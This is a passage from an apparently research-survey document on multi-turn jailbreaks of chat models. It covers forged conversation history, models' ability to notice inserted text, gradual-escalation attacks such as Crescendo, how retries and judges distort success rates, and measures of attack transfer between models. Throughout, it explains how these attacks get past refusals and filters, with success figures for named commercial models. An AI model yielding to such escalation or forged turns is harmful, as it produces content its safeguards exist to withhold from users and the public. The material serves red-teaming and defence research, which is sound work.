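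|---|---|---|
| Last request alone | 37.5% | 9.0% |
| Dialogue in one user message | 73.5% | 29.0% |
| Dialogue in separate messages | 97.5% | 90.0% |

Sending the words in one user message was enough to raise the rate of seriously harmful answers from 37.5% to 73.5%, so the words accounted for most of the rise. The separate messages mattered more for the worst answers. Here the false labels look very powerful, much more so than in the previous section's comparisons of single and split prompts, where every message came from the user.

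However, the comparison probably overstates the effect. The search developed these dialogues in the separate-message format and selected the ones that worked well in it, but nobody ran a similar search for the single-message format. A fair test would give each format its own search with the same number of attempts. In the control, gpt-oss-120B also gave seriously harmful answers to 48% of the last requests sent alone, although it had refused every plain request in the study's main experiment. This difference is unexplained, but it may be because the last requests were rewordings of the original ones.

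Exact markers may matter less when the imitation is good. Ye and colleagues found that models identify a speaker largely by style. In one experiment, they replaced the plausible arguments in their invented reasoning with absurd ones, such as permission to help because the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%. A model that took the text for a user's argument should have rejected the absurd versions more often, so the similar rates suggest that it treated the text as a conclusion it had already reached. However, this experiment imitated reasoning, and an imitated exchange of user and assistant messages may not carry the same authority.

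### Whether models can notice

If false history works because a model mistakes someone else's words for its own, a model that can tell the difference might be harder to fool. Wang and colleagues call this ability prefill awareness and published the main study of it in June 2026. They divide it into detection, where the model says when asked that it did not write the text, and resistance, where the model moves away from the position expressed in the text.

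The researchers wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, phrased each in seven ways, and kept only the questions that a model always answered the same way. They avoided harmful content because a model that declines to continue a harmful message may simply be refusing as usual, without recognizing that it didn't write the message. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, either as false reasoning, as the start of the current answer, or as an earlier turn.

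Claude Opus 4.5 did best with false reasoning, detecting 35% of it. With no false positives, its balanced accuracy was 67.6%, the average of its accuracy on foreign and on genuine text, where guessing would give 50%. It resisted more often, in 48.6% of cases. These figures are for quick answers without reasoning, and they depend heavily on the questions asked. With the most helpful prompting the researchers tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the false reasoning. Warning models in advance raised both detection and resistance, but also led them to misidentify more of their own text as foreign.

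Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models (a correlation of 0.08). Opus 4.5 also sometimes did one without the other. When the false text opened the current answer, the model identified it as foreign but complied in 28% of cases, and resisted without identifying it in 12%. When the false text was an earlier turn, those figures were 4% and 28%.

This seems to be because detection and resistance depend on different features of the text. Detection depends heavily on style. When another model rephrased the false reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but did not consistently resist it more. Detection fell when the false text imitated the target model's own writing. Resistance depends on whether the text contradicts what the model would normally say. The odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high, depending on the model, when the text argued against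 the model's preference as when it argued for it. A model can therefore return to its usual answer because it prefers that answer, without noticing that the text is false.

For jailbreaks, resistance is more useful than detection. An attacker can avoid detection by copying the model's style, but still has to ask for something that the model's training opposes. A model that detects a false start but continues it has not stopped the attack. Models also rarely detect tampering unprompted. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and just asked the model to continue, only two of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, ever remarked on the change, and they seldom did.

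High detection rates can also be misleading. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which the earlier assistant turns described serious misbehaviour. The researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving that way, so they could not check whether it would have disowned those as well. It may have, since Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything in a set of programming transcripts, including most of its own successful work. Some models also relied on accidental clues, such as hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the messages.

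Brůna and colleagues suggest that prefill awareness may help explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted their prefills. This is plausible, since Haiku was one of the four models that detected inserted text better than chance in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. But Anthropic also says it tests for susceptibility to prefills before release, and training a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer could produce the same resistance without awareness. Brůna and colleagues did not ask Haiku whose words it was continuing, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

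## Attacks that escalate over genuine turns

In gradual escalation, the attacker writes only the user's messages and the model writes all the replies. The attacker opens with an ordinary question, and each later message asks for a little more or builds on the model's last answer. The model produces the forbidden content at the end, sometimes in response to a message that would look harmless on its own. Because the attacker forges nothing, signing the conversation record or keeping it on the provider's servers would not stop the attack.

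### Crescendo and the Contextual Interaction Attack

The best-known attack of this kind is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They first tested it by hand on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, trying each of ten forbidden tasks up to four times per model. It succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task, although in two of those the finished answer triggered a filter on Google's Gemini service.

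An automated version of the attack used GPT-4 to write each new message based on the target's last reply. When the target refused, the program deleted the refused question from the conversation and tried a different wording, up to ten times. The conversation the target saw therefore contained only genuine messages, but it left out any refusals.

*Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Contextual Interaction Attack, in which a separate model writes two preliminary questions in advance for each forbidden request. The attacker sends the same questions to every target. Human judges found that the attack succeeded on 86% of 50 requests for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 52% for Llama 2 7B and 12% for Claude 2. So gradual escalation can work without adapting to the model's replies, at least on some models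 of that period.

### Why genuine turns might get past a refusal

Researchers have proposed that these attacks may work because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, and they use the same idea to explain why false earlier turns work. Russinovich and colleagues believe that Crescendo exploits a model's attention to recent text, especially text the model wrote itself.

Their swearword experiment, described earlier, gives this idea mixed support. With all three requests in order, Llama 2 70B complied with the last one 99.9% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the first request was missing. But when the last request named the word instead of referring back to it, compliance fell below 1%. The model's earlier replies were the same in both versions, so consistency with them can't explain the difference. The explicit word in the newest message seems to have triggered the refusal.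 This was a single example, and the researchers estimated compliance from the probability of the reply's first word.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence against the consistency explanation. The researchers took five successful Crescendo conversations with two versions of Llama 3 8B and pasted each into one user message, which removed the labels that marked the replies as the assistant's. The model's internal activity barely changed, and the attack generally still worked. Its success apparently didn't depend on the model treating the earlier replies as its own.

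Cheng and colleagues found something similar on Llama 2 13B, with 15 requests tried twice each:

| What the model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two preliminary questions and the request, in separate turns | 87.6% |
| Both questions in one turn, then the request | 73.3% |
| Both questions and the request in one message, without answers | 40.0% |
| Questions, Llama's own answers and the request in one message | 87.6% |
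| Questions, another model's answers and the request in one message | 93.3% |

The 87.6% is probably a misprint for 86.7%, since no number of successes in 30 trials gives 87.6%. Removing the answers made the attack less effective, but removing the message boundaries did not. Answers from Mixtral, a model with weaker safety training, worked at least as well as Llama's own. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the model responds to the content of the earlier answers, regardless of who wrote them. *ContextualJailbreak* found a much larger benefit from separate messages, but it had developed its dialogues in that format.

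Another proposed cause is that safety training mostly uses short exchanges. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with circuit breakers, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. The training examples were single requests with their answers. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. In this test, they only reduced the success rate of automated Crescendo attacks from 64.2% to 54.2%.

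To see why, the researchers trained a classifier to tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the model's internal activity. It was more than 99% accurate on answers to single requests. They then applied it to the final, harmful answer of each Crescendo conversation, varying how many of the earlier turns the model could read. The more turns the model could read, the less harmful the classifier tended to rate the same answer. The largest drop usually came when the model could read one earlier turn instead of none.

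This fits the idea that the model's representation of harm, learned from single requests, doesn't carry over to conversations. But the classifier was also trained on single requests, so it may have picked up some other difference between the two. Hiding the model's earlier replies made the final answer register as more harmful in some conversations but made little difference in others, where the user's mild wording probably had more influence.

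The remaining explanation is that a filter outside the model could miss a harmful aim spread over several messages if it judges each message separately. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that calculates how training a model to comply with a message would change its weights, and compares that change with the pattern typical of unsafe requests. They measured how often the detector scored a random attack higher than a random harmless conversation, so 50% is no better than guessing.

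When the detector scored each user message separately on Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 81% on human-written multi-turn jailbreaks but only 50% on successful Crescendo conversations. Scoring three consecutive user messages at a time lowered the Crescendo figure to 31%, which means the attacks usually looked safer than ordinary conversations. Scoring all the user's messages at once gave 32%.

Reading one message at a time is therefore only part of the problem. The detector did not read the model's replies, where the harmful content of a Crescendo conversation tends to appear. Results from a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, also gave little support for longer windows. Even against the human-written attacks, its scores were close to chance, rising from 56% with single messages to 59% with all of them. Filters that also read the replies are among the defences discussed later.

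### The same request with and without its history

A direct way to test whether an attack needs the earlier turns is to send its last message both with and without them. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) did this on a large scale in *Automating Deception*. They credit the question to *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025).

They used GPT-5 to generate 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each scenario has five user messages, which start with general questions and end with a harmful request under an innocent pretext. In one condition, the researchers sent all five in order and kept the model's real replies in the record. In the other, they sent only the fifth, as a new conversation. Seven models gave these success rates:

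| Model | Illegal: with history | Illegal: without | Offensive: with history | Offensive: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

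For illegal activities, history raised the success rate by 32.8 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and 32.0 on GPT-4o. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. On GPT-4o mini, the 95% confidence intervals are 30.6% to 36.5% with history and 0.3% to 1.4% without. GPT-5 nano gained only 2.6 points, and its intervals overlap.

The design rules out several other explanations for the increase. The final message contained the pretext in both conditions, so the increase measures what the earlier turns added. The messages followed a fixed script, so the attacker could not adapt them to the replies. The program resent a message only after a technical error, not after a refusal.

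The experiment can't show whether the separate messages matter or only their contents, because removing the history takes away both. A third condition, with the whole conversation pasted into one message, would have separated the two effects. The comparison may also favour the conversational version, because Kumarappan and Mujoo chose the script after trying several kinds of framing but didn't search in the same way for the best single message.

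The results for offensive content are harder to interpret. Conversation history lowered the success rate by 7.8 points on GPT-4o and 10.6 on GPT-5 mini, so a longer conversation does not always help the attacker. But the judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was instructed to treat quotation marks or bold type as signs that the model had written the requested article, which counted as success. Kumarappan and Mujoo acknowledge that this could inflate the rates. One "successful" answer from GPT-5 was a fictional defence of edgy jokes, introduced with a statement that it was not an endorsement. The final message alone succeeded 71% to 88% of the time, so much of this half of the test may have measured willingness to explain an unpleasant opinion. In a check across both categories, the judge agreed with human raters 98% of the time, but the raters followed the same rules.

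The conversation history hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the researchers counted a request as refused even when a filter blocked it before the model wrote anything, so Gemini's low attack success rates describe Google's service as a whole and not necessarily the model. Claude 3 Haiku also resisted the attacks well, with or without the history. Chat models therefore differ in how vulnerable they are to gradual escalation.

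### How much comes from trying again

A long attack also gives the attacker more chances, and sceptics can argue that these explain its advantage. A request with a 10% chance of success has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of working at least once in ten independent tries. A study that allows ten tries in a conversation but only one with a single prompt could therefore report 65% against 10%, even if the conversation made no individual try more likely to succeed.

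An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on whether it counts every run or only whether a task succeeded at least once. Russinovich and colleagues ran the original Crescendo attack on GPT-4 ten times per task. It succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average, but at least once on 98% of tasks. For PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, the same two figures were 40% and 76%. If every PAIR run had had an independent 40% chance of success, the second figure would have been over 99%. It was lower because some tasks were much harder than others, and retrying a nearly hopeless task gains little. Assuming the same chance for every task therefore tends to overstate what retries achieve when tasks vary in difficulty.

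Even Crescendo's average of 56.2% includes some retrying, since each run allowed up to ten reworded questions after refusals. *MT-JailBench* ran five multi-turn attacks on four models, first with the attacks' original settings and up to 50 messages, and then in a fairer test that allowed at most ten messages, three retries per turn and no restarts.

The limits lowered the success rates of three of the attacks by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model, so the sceptics have a good case for those three. But Crescendo's success rate changed by no more than 5 points in either direction, which could easily be chance with 159 tasks. On GPT-5, for example, it rose from 24.1% to 24.8%. The fifth attack, Foot-In-The-Door, lost at most 7.5 points, but its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three different judges had to agree that an answer was harmful.

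*MT-JailBench* still allowed some retries, so it shows only that Crescendo doesn't need many. Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment answers the objection better, because it gave each side one try and still found a gap of more than 30 points on two models. Published comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn success, such as Cisco's (covered in a later section), are hard to interpret unless both sides had the same number of attempts.

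### How many of the turns are necessary

An attack that needs some history may not need all of it. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took successful attacks, removed one earlier exchange at a time, left the final message unchanged, and had the target model write a new final reply. Removing an exchange made the attack fail in 47.1% of cases and did not change the outcome in the other 52.9%.

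The 47.1% is probably too high. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so some attacks would have failed the second time even with the full history. If a model complied with the complete conversation 80% of the time, a fifth of the exchanges would appear necessary even if none were. On the other hand, two exchanges that each seem unnecessary may have the same effect, so removing both would stop the attack.

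The order of the messages may also matter. In the successful attacks that He and colleagues examined, the user's messages tended to start safe and become more harmful. Failed attacks often became too explicit early or stayed too mild until the end. Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from an early refusal, but those on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, published in October 2026, removed messages only from the beginning. They took the last *k* user messages of an attack, sent them unchanged in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. If the original attack reached a harm score of *v* and the shortened version reached *v*ₖ, the effective horizon is

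*H* = the smallest *k* for which *v*ₖ ≥ *v* − ε,

where ε is the loss of score that the researchers were willing to accept. If an attack took five messages but the last two are enough to reach the same score, its effective horizon is 2, or 40% of its length.

Wei and colleagues measured this for two automated attacks, X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B and TROJail on Llama 3.1 8B. For successful attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged about 50% to 60% of the original length, a reduction they call effective-horizon compression. For two-turn attacks, the average was 73% for X-Teaming and 68% for TROJail. Each two-turn attack can only have a value of 50% or 100%, so the final message alone must have been enough in about 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail ones. In a larger test with 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average was 51%, or between two and three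 messages.

The retry problem affects this measurement too. A five-turn attack gives the researchers up to five versions to replay, and one chance success with a short version is enough to make the horizon look short. Attacks that no replay reproduced have no effective horizon, so they can't raise the average. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates.

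Extra history can even hinder an attack. In another experiment, they continued failed X-Teaming attacks on six models for five more turns, starting from each attack's most harmful point. Attacks that kept only the history needed to reach that point gained about 7 percentage points more than those that kept all of it. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that success rose from 20% with no preliminary questions to 73.3% with one, then changed little after the second.

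The claim that turns matter holds in a narrower form, since a few earlier turns can make a large difference on some models, even without retries. But the length of an attack is a poor guide to how many turns it needs, because many of them are used to find messages that work. Wei and colleagues note that the discarded messages may have helped the attacker discover the later ones, so an attack that works in two messages may still have taken five to find. Another attacker could then send those two messages without repeating the search. Wei and colleagues replayed each shortened attack only on the model where it had originally succeeded, so their results don't show whether it would work on another company's model.

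## What counts as transfer and how it is measured

An attack transfers when it was made for or found on one system and succeeds against another. Researchers use "transfer" for three different results: a fixed conversation works unchanged on another system, a strategy works after the attacker adapts it, or an automated attacker trained on one system succeeds on another. These results differ in how strongly they support the claim that an attack generalises across chat APIs.

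### Three kinds of transfer

In a replay, the attacker sends the same conversation to a second system. *ContextualJailbreak* replayed 40 false dialogues on five commercial models. Replay is simple with false history, because the attacker supplies both sides of the conversation. With genuine turns, only the user's messages stay fixed. The second model writes its own replies, so a later user message may refer to something that isn't in them. The attacker could also copy the first model's replies, but this turns gradual escalation into a false-history attack, which needs an interface that accepts assistant messages the model didn't write.

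An attacker can also reuse a strategy and work out new messages for each system, as automated Crescendo does. *MT-JailBench* combined Crescendo's method of writing messages with another attack's rules for retrying, and the combination outperformed both original attacks on 19 of 21 models. The strategy was clearly not tied to one company. But the attacker searched for new messages on every model, so the result doesn't show that any single conversation would work on a second model.

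In the third kind, researchers train a model to attack one system and then use it against another. *SEMA* trains an attacker that writes a whole series of user messages without seeing the target's replies. Such an attacker's success on a new system is close to a replay, because no search took place there. An attacker that reads the new system's replies and adjusts is closer to an adapted strategy, and its success depends partly on how many adjustments the experimenters allow.

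Replaying the same conversation on a second system gives the strongest support for the claim that a jailbreak "generalises across APIs", provided that nobody used the second system to choose the conversation. The attacker fitted nothing to that system, so the success must come from something the two systems share. That could be the interface, but it could also be similar training or a request that most models would answer anyway. Adapting a strategy to each system gives weaker support. It shows that an attacker can find some way to jailbreak each system, which is what providers worry about, but the attack may exploit a different weakness each time.

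If a replay fails, a small change of wording might still have worked. A long adaptive search that finds nothing is therefore better evidence that a system resists the strategy.

### Counting shared successes

*MultiBreak*, published in May 2026, is a collection of 10,389 scripted multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 harmful aims. It defines transfer from model *i* to model *j* as

transfer(*i* → *j*) = |*V*ᵢ ∩ *V*ⱼ| / |*V*ᵢ|,

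where *V*ᵢ is the set of conversations that succeed on model *i*. In words, it is the share of the attacks successful on *i* that also succeed on *j*.

Suppose researchers send the same 200 conversations to two models, and 80 succeed on model A, 60 on model B, and 48 on both.

| | From A to B | From B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 48/80 = 60% | 48/60 = 80% |
| Expected by chance | 60/200 = 30% | 80/200 = 40% |
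| Lift (transfer ÷ chance) | 2 | 2 |

The chance figures assume that success on one model is independent of success on the other. If so, 30% of the conversations that worked on A would also work on B, the same rate as for all 200. The observed rate is 60%, twice that. Transfer from B to A is higher, at 80%, because fewer attacks worked on B and the same 48 shared successes are a larger share of them. The lift is the same in both directions, so the higher rate doesn't mean that attacks found on B are better.

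Differences in how easily requests succeed can often explain a lift above 1. Suppose 100 of the requests are mild and 100 are serious. Of the mild requests, 70 succeed on A and 55 on B. Of the serious ones, 10 succeed on A and 5 on B. If the two models' successes are unrelated within each group, about 39 conversations will still succeed on both, compared with the 24 expected by chance across the whole set. The lift is then 1.6, although the models share only a tendency to answer mild requests. Researchers can check for this by sending the plain requests as a control and calculating the lift separately for easy and hard ones.

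*MultiBreak* reports the success rate on each model but not how often the same conversations succeeded on more than one. Its conversations succeeded on the first try 74.8% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini and 67.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard. Given those rates, anywhere from 57% to 91% of the conversations that succeeded on GPT-4.1 mini could also have succeeded on Gemini, and the share would be 67.7% if success on the two models were independent. The attacks therefore worked widely, but it remains unknown whether success on one model predicted success on the other.

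A smaller experiment comes closer to a clean replay. The researchers trained an attack generator against gpt-oss-20b, an open model, and sent the resulting 880 conversations to GPT-5. Llama Guard classified 36.5% as successful on gpt-oss-20b and 32.4% on GPT-5, a small drop given that GPT-5 is much stronger. However, both models come from OpenAI, so the experiment tests transfer from an open model to a commercial one, not between companies.

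### A second set of measures

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), reran 13 published attacks and scored them on several measures. They define cross-model transferability, η, as the share of all the prompts made for a source model that succeed on a target model, whether or not they had succeeded on the source. Dividing η by α, the attack's success rate on the source, gives the transfer ratio:

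γ = η / α.

If the 200 conversations in the example were all made for model A, η would be 60/200, or 30%, and γ would be 30/40, or 0.75. *MultiBreak*'s formula gives 60% for the same data, so a paper that reports "30% transfer" and another that reports "60% transfer" may have identical results. γ also doesn't depend on which conversations succeeded, so it would be 0.75 even if no conversation worked on both models.

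A high ratio does not always mean that an attack transfers well. Three single-prompt attacks had average ratios above 1, with a high of 2.62. Xu and colleagues attribute this to source models having stronger safety training than the targets, so that prompts that mostly failed on the source succeeded on the target.

A third measure describes how evenly an attack's success is spread. If an attack succeeds at rates α₁ to α_N on *N* models, its concentration index is

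CIPA = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)².

Economists use the same index to measure whether a few firms dominate a market. With ten models, it runs from 0.10, for equal success on all of them, to 1, for success on only one. Its inverse is roughly the number of models over which the success is spread. One attack in the comparison succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four, and its index was 0.16, or about six models. The index measures only how evenly success is spread, so an attack that works 1% of the time on every model would still get the best score, 0.10.

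ActorBreaker, the only multi-turn attack among the 13, plans a series of questions in advance and can switch to another plan if the first fails. It ranked near the top for breadth, with the second-highest average success rate over ten models (61.35%) and an index of 0.11, tied for the lowest. Success ranged from 25.0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, with 35.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures come from running the attack on each model, so they measure the success of a strategy that adapts.

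ActorBreaker's strategy transferred better than the conversations it produced. When Xu and colleagues generated its prompts on one of four source models and replayed them on three others, the average success rate was 30.59%, fourth among the 13 attacks, and the average transfer ratio was 0.62. All three targets were open models, so the replay results don't cover commercial services. Xu and colleagues also excluded prefills from their tests, and one example is weak evidence for ranking multi-turn attacks as a class.

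### What can distort a transfer rate

#### Selection

Researchers often replay only the conversations that worked best. *MultiBreak* accepted a generated conversation if automatic judges scored it as successful in at least 75% of its tests on four open models, and rewrote some of the near misses. The researchers say they generated the data with open models only, but they had filtered the older conversations they started from by success against seven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This selection makes sense for building a difficult benchmark. But it means that the success rates on commercial models describe attacks that had already worked on several open models, and that were built from conversations chosen partly for working on older models from the same companies.

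A conversation that worked once on model A might fail on A the next time, because the model's replies vary. If the 80 attacks that worked on A succeed only 70% of the time when replayed on A, then a 60% success rate on B is a loss of 10 percentage points, not 40. Few conclusions about lost success are safe unless researchers also replay the attacks on the original model.

#### Judges

*MultiBreak* contains an example of the problem described earlier, in which a judge makes different errors on different models. On a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, its conversations succeeded 83.3% of the time according to Llama Guard, but 26.6% according to GPT-4o mini. On GPT-4.1 mini, the rates were 74.8% and 80.4%, respectively. The DeepSeek model was therefore more vulnerable than GPT-4.1 mini according to Llama Guard, but only about a third as vulnerable according to GPT-4o mini.

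No automatic judge was clearly the best when compared with human raters. The raters agreed with a GPT-based judge on 91.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers but only 13.4% of DeepSeek's. They agreed with Llama Guard on 77.2% of DeepSeek's answers, but it labelled 60% of the harmless ones as harmful. Agreement between two automatic judges also varied by subject. On DeepSeek's answers, it was 22% for unlicensed legal advice and 91% for financial theft.

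The judges that helped select *MultiBreak*'s conversations also scored its main results. When *MultiBreak* used two newer judges, the success rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 67.7% and 69.6% to 54.7% and 58.6%. Stricter standards may explain some of the fall, but the rates would also be expected to fall if the attacks had become fitted to the original judges.

#### Unequal numbers of tries

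More tries raise an attack's success rate, as the previous section explained, and can make the attack look more general than it is. *MT-JailBench* tested an attack called Chain of Attack on GPT-4o and GPT-5. With its original settings and its own judge, the attack succeeded on 92.5% of tasks on GPT-4o and 81.1% on GPT-5. When *MT-JailBench* limited the number of tries and required three judges to agree, the rates fell to 44.7% and 11.3%. These stricter rules reduced the success rate on GPT-5 from 88% of the GPT-4o rate to 25%.

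Extra tries can also hide a real difference between attacks. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and one try per conversation, *MultiBreak* had a success rate of 80.4% on GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 58.2% for an older collection, RedQueen. With ten tries, the rates were 93.2% and 93.0%. Comparisons between systems should therefore use the same number of tries for each system and also report single-try results.

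#### Models that change

A provider can change a model or its filters without announcing it or changing the product's name. If researchers test one company's system in March and another's in June, a difference between the results may come from an update in between. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack can stop working on newer versions within the same model family. They give dated versions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Max but list o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash by their general names, which makes those results harder to repeat. Even a dated version identifies only the model, and a provider may update the filters separately. Testing all the systems within the same few days would leave less time for either kind of update, and repeating the source test at the end could help reveal one.

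#### API tests reported as product tests

*MT-JailBench* treats its results on commercial models as measurements of a whole system, because a filter may have stopped an attack that the model would have answered. These results cover the system behind the API, not the consumer app, so an attack that works on GPT-5 through an API needs a separate test on ChatGPT before anyone reports that it transfers to the product.

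Testing every model under the same conditions removes some of these problems. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 attacks and ran them on ten models with one set of requests, one protocol and GPT-4o as the judge. Its success rates differed from the published ones by only 0.26 percentage points on average, but large positive and negative differences can cancel out in that average. Cisco used the same testing software and prompts for 15 closed models. Neither approach corrects for a judge that is more accurate on one model than on another.

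### Similar internals as a rival explanation

Even a clean replay does not show why the attack worked on both systems. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, attribute transfer to how models represent text internally. On this account, a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents its input, and another model that represents text in much the same way will have much the same flaw. The explanation does not involve a shared interface.

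An earlier version of the study, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the experiments in detail. The researchers tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. The researchers measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by averaging its ten scores. They counted it as a success on the target model if at least one answer scored 0.5 or higher.

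To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity at the end of each one. For every prompt, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Two models are similar, by this measure, if they largely agree on which prompts belong together:

similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either).

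Using harmless prompts was a sensible choice, because the measure can't then simply pick up two models that refuse the same things.

The researchers then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. It was a good predictor for every pair of highly similar models, but for only some dissimilar pairs. Similarity therefore seems to favour transfer without being necessary for it. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

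Other factors, such as shared training data, could also produce this correlation, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions while preserving its own refusals. The largest gain in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated.

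This is good evidence that something inside the models affects transfer, since the interface stayed the same. It is less certain that similarity, as measured, is the cause. Imitation also changes other things, including style and the range of tasks a model can do, and the researchers note that transfer and similarity did not rise in step during training. They also found that imitation within one family barely changed similarity, so it would make a useful control. If transfer barely changed there too, the evidence that similarity is the cause would be stronger.

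The study doesn't establish whether attacks that exploit a conversation transfer across commercial systems. Every test used a single prompt and a single reply, so no attack depended on earlier turns, and no target was a commercial system. The interface never varied, so the experiments can't measure its effect on transfer. The published version reports that jailbreaks which assign the model a persona transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. Gradual escalation and false histories mostly use ordinary language, so the theory would predict that they also transfer fairly well, but that is an extrapolation.

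*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested attacks that directly altered a language model's internal representations. They jailbroke the models they were built on but failed to transfer to others, whereas attacks made in a shared form of input often do transfer. A later abstract, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that text is a shared form of input, while each model that reads images converts them into its own internal form. A shared form of input therefore seems to matter for transfer, as well as similar internals. But the shared input here is text, which can be entered in a plain text box just as well as in a list of labelled messages.

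The two explanations are compatible, since an interface can make an attack possible without determining whether it succeeds, as the earlier split between the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models showed. To separate the two causes, researchers could send the same conversations both as labelled messages and as a single message, to pairs of similar and dissimilar models. If the interface causes transfer, the labelled version should transfer better even between dissimilar models. If similar internals cause it, transfer should depend much more on the choice of pair than on the format.

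## What tests on commercial chat models found

Tests of multi-turn attacks on commercial models give very different results, even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers about 4%, 13% or 97% of the time, depending on the test. Much of this variation comes from differences in the attacker's skill, the number of tries and the definition of success.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

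Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They counted xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as two models, one with reasoning on and one with it off. Both researchers work at Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products. They sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts (30,090 in total). They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt each message to the model's replies.

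The table gives the success rates for nine of the 15:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

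The other six, four Claude models and the two small versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.2% and 16.2%.

GPT-5.4 did much better than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in single-prompt tests but worse in multi-turn tests. Five models did worse over several turns than on single prompts, by more than 15 percentage points, and all three Nova models did better by more than 25.

Cisco's single-prompt and multi-turn tests used different attacks, so the difference between a model's two rates doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment comes much closer, because it sent the same final message with and without its history. Still, if Cisco's multi-turn attacks had simply been stronger or weaker than its single prompts, every model's rate should have moved in the same direction. They didn't, so the models must differ in which kinds of attack they resist.

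Conley and Chang don't explain why the Nova models did better in conversation. These models may be unusually weak against the ready-made templates among the single prompts. The most successful type, which Cisco calls Imposter AI, worked 37.5% of the time across all models.

In a summary of the study, Cisco says the results confirm its earlier tests of eight open models, in which multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. The Nova results don't fit that pattern. Cisco also suggests that the gap between multi-turn and single-prompt success rates tends to be wider at companies that publicly emphasise capability than at those that emphasise safety. Five companies are too few to establish this, and models from the same company can differ a great deal. For example, multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its Mini and Nano versions.

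#### The effect of a reasoning setting

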